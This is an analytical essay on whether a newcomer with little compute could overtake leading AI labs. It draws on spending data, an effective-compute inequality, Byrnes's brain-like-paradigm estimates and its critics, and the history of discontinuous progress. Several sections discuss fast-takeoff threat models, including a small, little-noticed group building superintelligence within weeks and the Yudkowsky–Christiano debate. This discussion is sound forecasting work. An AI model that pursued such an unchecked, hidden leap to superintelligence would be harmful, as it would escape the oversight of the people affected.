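# Could a hidden algorithmic or hardware breakthrough let a newcomer overtake the leading AI labs?

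## What overtaking the leaders would require

A frontier lab is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, with the largest computing budgets. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which collects data on the inputs to AI, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn to write, program and operate a computer, first from very large amounts of text and then from practice on set tasks. A model's capability depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into it, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For about a decade, more compute has meant better models. Compute costs money, and the companies with the most compute have mostly stayed ahead.

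A newcomer, meaning an organisation that lacks frontier-scale compute and is not among the leaders, might overtake them by finding an algorithm or chip that achieves far more per dollar. Such a breakthrough could be hidden because nobody has discovered it yet, in which case the leaders are as free to find it as anyone else. It could also be hidden because whoever discovered it is keeping it secret. Whether it helps a newcomer then depends largely on who discovered it, since a frontier lab can keep secrets as well as a start-up can.

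### Where the compute goes

A lab first uses compute for experiments. Its researchers train small models to see which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. A final training run then produces the model that the company does release. After that, the company needs chips to run the model for its customers, which is called inference.

Outsiders usually quote the price of the final run, which is a small part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 at about $5 billion, with 9.6% of it going to final runs. A newcomer that matched those runs dollar for dollar would still lack the other nine tenths, which paid for knowing what to put into them. (The shares are of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than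 final runs do, so the split in actual FLOP is probably less lopsided.)

Inference takes a growing share of OpenAI's compute. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Anthropic leans further towards research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the company's IPO prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

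### How large the gap is

The challengers with the best-documented accounts are two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which had to publish their costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares them with Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. The two companies' half-year results allow a rough update. MiniMax (2026) reported research and development expenses of $296.9 million for the first half of 2026, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) gives Zhipu's as 2.1 billion yuan, roughly $310 million. Both figures include salaries.

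| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion |
| MiniMax, January–June 2026 | under $297 million | at most $96 million |
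| Zhipu, January–June 2026 | under about $310 million | no figure |

The figures cover different periods, and Anthropic's for 2025 come from press reports of its projections. Scaled to a full year, Anthropic's 2025 figure is about eleven times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly ten times as much on research compute alone as the two companies' entire research budgets combined, and about twenty times as much as either one's. The gap in compute is wider still, because the MiniMax and Zhipu budgets also include researchers' pay.

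The gap between MiniMax and OpenAI is even larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute spending at about $16 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2026, the latter based on testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. If MiniMax kept to its first-half pace, it would spend under $0.8 billion that year on research and serving customers combined, or about one sixtieth as much. A dozen people with a clever idea would start much further back than MiniMax, which is a listed company with $1.3 billion in cash.

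The leaders are also growing faster than MiniMax and Zhipu. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. MiniMax multiplied its research budget by about 2.4 in the year to mid-2026, and Zhipu increased its budget by 37%.

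The leading labs are closer to one another in compute than a newcomer is to any of them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit), while SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 615,000. A threefold gain in efficiency could therefore change the order of the leaders, but a company with one fiftieth of their compute would still be well behind all of them after the same gain.

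A newcomer could in principle rent the compute it needs to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and investors would presumably fund a group generously if it could prove a fiftyfold gain. But the market is tight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and that compute costs the company significantly more on short-term contracts than under its multi-year deals. A newcomer in a hurry would be buying at short-term prices and competing with Anthropic for supply.

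### Passing the leader, catching up, and costing less

Leapfrogging means passing the leaders in capability, so that the newcomer's model can do things that none of theirs can. People often use the word for two lesser achievements as well.

A newcomer can come close to a leader's results without overtaking it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and offers a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the guess is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute. But OpenAI had invented the reasoning model and released o1 months earlier, so DeepSeek was approaching a level the leader had already reached. In 2026 Zhipu made a narrower claim for its GLM-5.3. The Standard reports that, according to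 the company, the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding vulnerabilities in code but lagged on the harder work of exploiting them.

The other is offering the same capability for less money. This can be a good business, and a newcomer that charges less can take customers from a frontier lab without ever having the most capable model. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, describes the long-term contest in AI as partly about delivering more intelligence at lower cost. The leaders compete on cost too. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware.

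Epoch AI distinguishes three ways a lab can get more out of limited compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Only inventing better methods gives a lab much chance of overtaking the leaders, though the other two can narrow the gap that a later breakthrough would have to overcome. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

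Followers may also save on experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research compute in 2024 as MiniMax did in the four quarters to September 2025, but only about 15 times as much on final training runs, based on Denain and Wu's figures for the share each company put into those runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, more than twice OpenAI's, which is consistent with a follower skipping trial and error. Zhipu's was 12.3%, which hardly fits that explanation, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Even if followers do save on experiments, a newcomer with an original method would save little, because nobody has yet done the experiments it needs.

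### The condition for overtaking

To weigh a better method against a bigger budget, researchers convert both into one quantity. A better method reaches a given level of capability with less compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match it at a stated scale. Epoch AI describes effective compute as this gain multiplied by the physical compute:

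effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × physical compute

Write C_L and C_N for the physical compute of the leader and the newcomer, and g_L and g_N for the gains of their methods over some common older method. If capability follows effective compute, the newcomer is ahead when

g_N × C_N > g_L × C_L

and dividing both sides by g_L × C_N gives

g_N / g_L > C_L / C_N

To overtake the leader, a newcomer needs an efficiency advantage larger than the leader's compute advantage. A breakthrough that both sides have, however large, doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies the newcomer's efficiency (g_N) and the leader's (g_L) by the same factor.

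Suppose a newcomer has one unit of compute and a leader has fifty, a somewhat smaller gap than the one between MiniMax and OpenAI, and both start with equally good methods. If the newcomer finds a method with a gain of 10, its effective compute is 10, still behind the leader's 50. A gain of 50 draws level. A gain of 100 gives the newcomer twice the leader's effective compute, so it is ahead while the leader lacks the method. Once the leader adopts it, the leader has 5,000 to the newcomer's 100, and the ratio is fifty to one again. Even a partial imitation worth a factor of 3 would lift the leader to 150, enough to retake first place.

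A newcomer's lead shrinks if the leader's compute grows faster, even if nobody copies the breakthrough. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending, and the newcomer's grows 2.4-fold, like MiniMax's research budget. The advantage the newcomer needs then rises from 50-fold to about 83-fold within a year, and a newcomer with an unshared 100-fold gain falls behind after about sixteen months. If the newcomer's success brought in enough money for its compute to grow faster than the leader's, the required advantage would fall instead.

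It is easy to get g_L wrong because the leader's methods include unpublished ones, and a newcomer can usually test its idea only against published methods. If the newcomer's method beats the best published one by a factor of 100, but the leader has privately improved on that published method by a factor of 5, the newcomer's real advantage is a factor of 20. In the example, the newcomer would believe it was ahead by a factor of two when it was actually behind.

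The formula also treats the gain as one number, although some of the most important historical gains grew with the amount of compute. It counts data, staff and customers only where they affect the gain. It is also hard to apply to a new paradigm, meaning a new family of learning methods rather than an improvement to today's. If the new family could do something that large language models cannot do at any budget, the gain would have no finite value, because no amount of compute spent on the old methods would match it. Budget differences would then matter only among those who had the new method.

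### Four conditions at once

A newcomer can overtake the leaders only if there is a method that improves on the leaders' own methods by more than the compute gap. A group without frontier-scale compute must discover that method and prove that it works. The method must also help that group more than it helps the leaders, by enough to satisfy the inequality above. Finally, the group's lead must last at least long enough to train a model and use it before the leaders have trained their own version. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that immediately knew how to reproduce a rival's method would still need about three months for the new training run.

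The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(leap) = P(exists) × P(found, given that it exists) × P(unequal benefit, given that a newcomer found it) × P(lasts, given all of that)

Because the four probabilities are multiplied, the leap is less likely than any single link unless the other three are certain. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance should give the leap 24%, or about 6% if each link gets 50%. Much of the enthusiasm for a hidden breakthrough is about the first link, the existence of a far cheaper method. A person can be nearly sure that such a method exists and still think it unlikely that a newcomer will overtake anyone with it.

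Multiplying the probabilities will also give too low a number if each link is guessed separately and pessimistically, because the links depend on one another. A method with a gain of 10,000 would clear a fiftyfold gap by so much that the leader might not catch up even by copying part of it, while a gain of 60 would leave almost no margin. There are also many newcomers, and only one of them has to succeed.

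Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference through efficiency, though it did not rule this out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks a leap is much more likely because he forecasts that a different paradigm that needs far less compute will replace large language models.

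## The argument that a far cheaper method is waiting to be found

Byrnes explains his forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The essay describes how a small group working on an obscure kind of AI might build a superintelligence, a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The group would need little money, and hardly anyone would notice its work until the end.

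He starts from the belief, which he says he won't argue for, that large language models will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them. His example of what they lack is that groups of people can found companies and grow them to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without outside help, which no AI could do in 2025. The rest of his argument matters even to readers who reject this belief, because a newcomer could use a much cheaper method to overtake the leaders even if language models would eventually have become superintelligent.

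### The brain as proof that a better algorithm exists

Byrnes argues that at least one very capable learning algorithm exists that nobody has written down. The cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, has about 100 million repeating units built on a similar plan. He takes it to run a single general-purpose learning algorithm that starts out random and acquires its knowledge during life. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how it works, but none has led to more than toy programs. In his view, a correct and complete theory would lead to a program that can do what people do.

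He then argues that the core of this algorithm is fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet humans with brains of this same design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

The genome only loosely limits how complicated the algorithm can be. A commenter under the essay points out that twenty separate innovations would fit in it easily, and that each could be hard to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that a thirty-page guide could convey the core of how language models work, even though people needed many years of research to work it out. Byrnes agrees that a short answer can take a long time to find, and compares such answers to mathematical proofs that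 look elegant in hindsight.

The brain is weaker evidence about cost. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) attributes most of this difference to causes other than a better algorithm in the brain. The teenager already has nearly two decades of experience, plus whatever evolution built in. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty when its objects were disguised. The brain is also very large, with around 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and larger networks generally need less data. Many known ways to learn more from each example use extra computation, so a method that needs little data may still be expensive.

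Byrnes replied under the post that he bases his low compute estimate mainly on how much calculation the brain does. He also thinks the brain really does learn from less data than AI. He argues that people born deaf and blind are about as clever as everyone else, although they miss nearly all of the sensory data that supposedly explains human learning. He adds that nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also doubts that AI has come much closer to the brain in this respect, writing in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI systems have improved mainly through more and better data. So there is probably something left to discover, though it might reduce the data needed without reducing the compute.

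### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes guesses that it will take roughly one gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a gaming PC) to run an AI with human ability and speed, or even to train one from scratch. He gives his reasoning in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), rather than in the 2025 one. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

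The calculation begins with the brain's synapses, which number about 10¹⁴. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, so the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report on the brain's computing power, allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes uses 1, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

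He considers even this generous, because programmers would use the brain's algorithm without simulating its cells. He compares this with software that imitates old game consoles. A program that reproduced the Super Nintendo perfectly had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He therefore divides the brain estimate by perhaps another 100, though he says he does so without justification.

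For training, he notes that raising someone to the age of twenty takes about twenty times as much brain computation as a year of that person's work. At the full 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that comes to

20 years × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

This would take an RTX 4090 about 24 years at full speed, or three months if the compute is reduced by the factor of 100. Training on a single card is therefore practical only if that factor, the one number Byrnes doesn't justify, is roughly right. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that one card might take many months and that he really expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. He also suggests that the new paradigm will need a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s could do in about three weeks at peak speed.

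Byrnes's estimate also applies to a later stage than the one that matters most to a newcomer. He gives a 75% chance that an RTX 4090 can run human-level AI three years after the method becomes widely known, when many people have had time to make it efficient. The first working version could need far more computing power.

A more cautious estimate, in a comment on the 2025 essay, puts the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in mid-2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The commenter was answering a sceptic who saw no reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Many research groups can now afford to try a learning method at the scale of a human life, which few could until recently.

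If the estimate is right, a small group that knew the method could afford the training run. MiniMax's research budget for the first half of 2026 would have paid for nearly 1,500 such runs. Anthropic's spending on research compute over the same six months would have paid for about 30,000, so the leading labs could still try far more ideas.

But no known method turns that much compute into a human-level mind. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek's R1 took about thirteen times as much and GPT-4 nearly seventy times as much, and neither could found and run a company unaided. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which, as the sceptic pointed out, had far more data than a single lifetime provides. If researchers had to repeat part of evolution's search, the $200,000 would be a small part of the total cost. The commenter gives some weight to both possibilities, and puts the chance of AGI within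 a decade at around 20% if progress with language models stalls.

### From a promising idea to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the point when the new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models, envisions millions of person-years for the same period. He thinks the period would last at most two years, and that a single training run might be enough. His estimate leaves out the research done before the paradigm looks relevant, which he expects to be most of the work.

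The number is a guess, but Byrnes gives reasons for thinking it small. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks that by the time such a system could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies. He can't think of any obstacle that would stall a system for long after it became impressive. If developers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 papers about the brain.

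Greenblatt draws a different lesson from AlphaZero. He estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took around 30 to 300 times more compute, and notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. If a newcomer needed all its compute to build its first useful system, a leader that knew the method and had fifty times as much compute could get most of the way to strongly superhuman performance first.

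This debate long predates large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a small team whose system improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected many modest improvements from many organisations, with no single project pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky later had a similar dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expects cruder versions of powerful AI to transform the economy first, so that world output doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, Christiano sees Yudkowsky's belief in the small-team scenario as a reason to doubt his judgement.

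Yudkowsky and Christiano have both suggested that intelligence might need surprisingly little computing power. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run on an Intel chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Christiano finds it conceivable that an AI as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would beat people at science. But Yudkowsky thinks people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to the 1995 computer, so even if he is right about what is possible, they might not find the method this century. He and Christiano disagree mostly about whether a series of worse but useful systems would come first.

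Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the small group, but he doesn't think the system has to improve itself. He thinks an AI that can do excellent AI research will already be good at everything else. Greenblatt thinks events have made Christiano's view somewhat more likely. Companies have invested enormous sums in AI before any superintelligence has appeared, and he considers this about twice as likely under the gradual view as under the sudden one.

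### Whether anyone would have found it, or noticed it

One objection is that, with billions of dollars at stake, somebody should already have found a far cheaper method if one exists. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano and concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in profitable technologies. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

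The suitcase is a poor comparison, since no industry was spending billions of dollars to find a better suitcase. The cortex is a better one, because it certainly works and decades of expensive research have not explained it. But that long failure also gives some reason to expect that the cortex will stay unexplained. The sceptic in the comments points out that neuroscience is an old field, and that the success of language models doesn't mean the brain's algorithm is one insight away.

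Greenblatt thinks the more serious problem is that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. Researchers would have part of the brain's method before they had all of it, and they would make up for the missing parts with more compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a cluster with much more compute to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the early version with language models, which would add to existing progress and might not cause a sudden jump.

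Another commenter supports him by arguing that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful to survive. If the brain's algorithm has twenty parts, a system with only some of them should already be useful. A third commenter replies that engineers might not discover the parts in the order that evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though cruder engines came first.

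Byrnes accepts that worse versions will come first, but he doesn't expect them to impress anyone. Language models can already do a great deal, and he thinks a brain-like system will do worse than they do until it is nearly complete. He also doubts that combining the two would help. A language model learns to say what people say in a given context, while a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means. Adding this kind of imitation to a brain-like system might make it worse at understanding. He thinks AI researchers already know about the individual parts of the brain that would be useful to borrow, apart from the cortex's own algorithm.

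Whether an early system would attract attention depends on what counts as impressive. One that wrote badly but learned to control a robot unusually quickly would interest people who follow robotics, and Byrnes allows that early versions might make money in that field. If frontier labs recognised the system's importance, they could put far more compute into it than its inventors could. A far cheaper method could therefore exist even if Greenblatt's objection is right, because the objection mainly lowers the chance that a newcomer would be the only one to have it.

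In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group has built powerful AI. This is too strict a test, because a newcomer could overtake the leaders in much less dramatic ways. His more useful estimate is a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He equates such a jump with perhaps 400 times more effective compute, which would more than make up for a fiftyfold compute gap. But the 10% covers jumps by anyone, including the frontier labs.

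### Rival architectures and unsuitable hardware

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Researchers have since built several alternatives, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. One of Byrnes's critics notes that these match the transformer without substantially beating it, and infers that the architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The critic also cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works.

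This is good evidence that changing the architecture alone won't bring a huge gain. It is weaker evidence against a new paradigm, because the rival architectures learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of a very large body of text. Another commenter replies that the bottleneck may lie in that whole approach. Architecture has also mattered before. Byrnes cites a 2020 study in which transformers and an older design, the LSTM, improved along different curves as researchers added compute.

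Other proposals would change how networks learn. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen suggests training extremely large networks on small, carefully filtered sets of varied data, with each training step changing the network much more than usual. He thinks this would save both data and compute. If he is right, the large gain would come from a new way of training neural networks, without anyone first having to decode the cortex.

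A brain-like algorithm might also run badly on existing chips. Neurons are slow and noisy and can communicate only in limited ways, so the brain's learning method had to evolve to cope with those limits. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such a method is unlikely to have an advantage on GPUs, which don't have the same limits. Researchers have designed many learning rules that imitate biology, but so far none matches the standard method on the largest models. Byrnes could answer that he is looking for the brain's general strategy, not its workarounds for the limits of neurons, but nobody can check that answer until someone can tell the two apart.

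His hardware comparison has a related weakness. A reply under the 2023 essay points out that a gaming card reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP per second only on dense matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables full of numbers. The brain's activity is sparse, with most synapses carrying no signal at any moment. A card that had to follow those scattered signals could run much slower than advertised.

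Memory may be a problem too. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, Byrnes raised his upper estimate of what an adult brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to about 100. He had assumed a graphics card with 16 gigabytes, but he kept his overall forecast. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and computing, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. Byrnes disagrees, but he lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's criticism.

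*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* arrives at a similar figure, estimating that training would probably take at least a thousand times the compute budget of the best consumer card. A thousand GPUs won't fit in a basement, but a well-funded start-up could afford them. A newcomer only has to overcome the leaders' compute advantage, which is far less demanding than training on a gaming PC. Byrnes could therefore underestimate the hardware needed by a factor of a thousand and still be right that a small company can train such a system.

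### How soon a new paradigm might arrive

Byrnes says that the next paradigm will probably take 5 to 25 years and that nobody really knows. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to make a better estimate. He is answering people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, and he first considers how big a change they have in mind. He says that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

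Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He expects an advance as important as deep learning in sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer will come within three years, and the same chance that one as important as deep learning will come within five.

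A simple formula reproduces his figures. If the last such advance was T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another x years is

P(wait > x) = T / (T + x)

The formula gives a 50% chance of waiting more than T years and a 75% chance of waiting more than T/3. For the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer (T = 9), that means a 25% chance that it arrives within 3 years. The formula also gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years. For the next one comparable to deep learning (T = 16), the corresponding figures are a little over 5 years and 48 years.

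The answer depends heavily on which past advance one counts from. Alexander's list also includes the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. Counting from then gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within eight months, but counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s, it takes more than twenty years to reach the same chance. Someone who agrees with Byrnes about how much the brain's algorithm differs from language models should probably count from 2010 or earlier.

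The rule also takes no account of why advances happen. In 2009 the last big step on Alexander's list was 42 years old, so the rule would have given about a 2% chance of another within a year. He dates the arrival of modern deep learning to 2010. One surprise doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but people who were watching computers get faster and datasets get larger had a better basis for a forecast than the rule provides.

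Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests, because AI now has many more researchers and AI systems will add to their work (though Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools). The effect could be large. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017, and the rule applies to the total effort since then, there would be a 25% chance of the next transformer arriving within about one year. But Alexander also says that frontier labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. Most of the new researchers may therefore be working on language models, and effort on alternatives may have grown much less.

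Even if the 25% estimate is right, it is the chance that anyone finds an important new paradigm, and Alexander expects the existing labs to be the ones that benefit. The transformer took five years to lead to a hit product, ChatGPT, and he says most of that time was spent scaling up. The labs have already built the computers, so any lab willing to commit to a new idea could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain. If language models stopped improving, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while the labs tried proposals they already had.

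While language models keep improving, the labs' caution gives outsiders some time to work on alternatives without much competition. That would end once the new method did something the labs couldn't ignore. Byrnes thinks superintelligence would follow within two years, and perhaps in the same week. By Alexander's account, the labs would have plenty of time to respond if it took close to two years, so Byrnes's small group could stay ahead only if it took much less.

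## When newcomers overtook leaders in computing

Byrnes and Alexander disagree about how much time the leading labs would have to respond to a sudden advance. Past technologies offer some evidence about this and about how often sudden advances happen.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is a broad search for sudden advances in technology. The researchers gathered suggestions, chose something measurable for each, such as the longest bridge span, and calculated how fast it had been improving. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had risen by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five and was 95 years ahead of its trend. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged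 the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point didn't fit it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas and finds that 12 of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. All of these jumps came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. None of the ten was in computing. For example, the ratings of the best chess programs rose between 1984 and 2018 without any jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

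The estimated frequency of large jumps depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. Grace reports an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which would mean about a 1% chance in a decade for a given trend. She also reports that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were such jumps, so a field that set ten new records in a decade would have about a 13% chance. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately picked trends they thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts offers its results only as a loose upper bound.

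The 100-year threshold is also far too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. Suppose AI methods become three times as efficient every year. A fiftyfold gain is then worth

log 50 / log 3 ≈ 3.6 years of progress

AI Impacts would not have counted this as even a moderate jump, which starts at ten years of progress. But it would let a newcomer match a leader with fifty times as much compute, so the rarity of hundred-year jumps is only weak evidence against a leap in AI.

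Eight of the ten jumps on the list came from large construction or military projects, which is less encouraging for newcomers. The project that produced nuclear weapons cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The other two jumps were the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber, and the 1987 discovery of a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) that worked above 90 kelvin. That discovery opened up a field in which others could quickly do better, and by 1988 researchers had found related materials that worked at around 125 kelvin.

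The flight also shows how steady progress can look sudden. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record speed then roughly quadrupled. A brain-like AI might similarly improve for years without beating language models at anything, as Byrnes expects, and then pass them at many tasks at once. But anyone who had followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted the new record. The labs could likewise follow a rival method's progress if its developers published their results.

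### How often algorithms improve

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took a more systematic approach. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps, in the worst case, grew more slowly as the problem got larger. A simple method of sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n log n, so the gain is

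n² / (n log n) = n / log n

This is a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million.

About half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had found a practical method for a problem that had been nearly impossible to compute. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress came in rare, large steps. Sherry and Thompson compared these gains with the improvement in computer hardware for three sizes of problem:

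| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Large gains are therefore much more common in algorithms than AI Impacts' list would suggest. However, Sherry and Thompson measured gains from the first algorithm in each family, which often just tried every possibility. A newcomer in AI has to improve on methods that thousands of well-paid people have already refined. Researchers improved 34% of the families known in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, perhaps because they had already found the easier improvements. The figures also apply only loosely to AI, because training a model isn't a problem with one exact answer.

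Sherry and Thompson began their count partly because people had been generalising from too few examples. In 2010, for example, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that better algorithms had contributed vastly more than faster processors in many areas. The council based this claim on a single type of algorithm, used to solve systems of linear equations.

The same problem affects stories about newcomers. Suppose 100 companies bet on new methods and three overtake the leader. If a historian writes about all three successes but only two of the 97 failures, readers will see a success rate of 60%, when the real rate is 3%. The cases below are famous, so they can show how a newcomer wins but not how often. There is, however, a fairly complete count of entrants for one industry.

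### Disk drives

*The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, a 1993 history by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, counts 138 firms that started making hard disk drives between 1956 and 1990. Of these, 103 failed and six more were absorbed by other companies. Yet new firms took the lead in four of the industry's six generations of products. Established leaders were thus in real danger, even though any one entrant had a poor chance of overtaking them. At most four of the 138 entrants, or about 3%, led one of those four generations.

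The winners' drives generally weren't better by the leaders' standards. In 1980 Seagate, a company less than two years old, introduced a 5-megabyte drive with 5.25-inch disks. According to the Computer History Museum's *1980*, it became the standard for personal computers and made Seagate an instant leader. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen compares typical drives of 1981. An 8-inch drive for minicomputers held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte, while a 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte. But the smaller drive fit in a desktop computer and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000.

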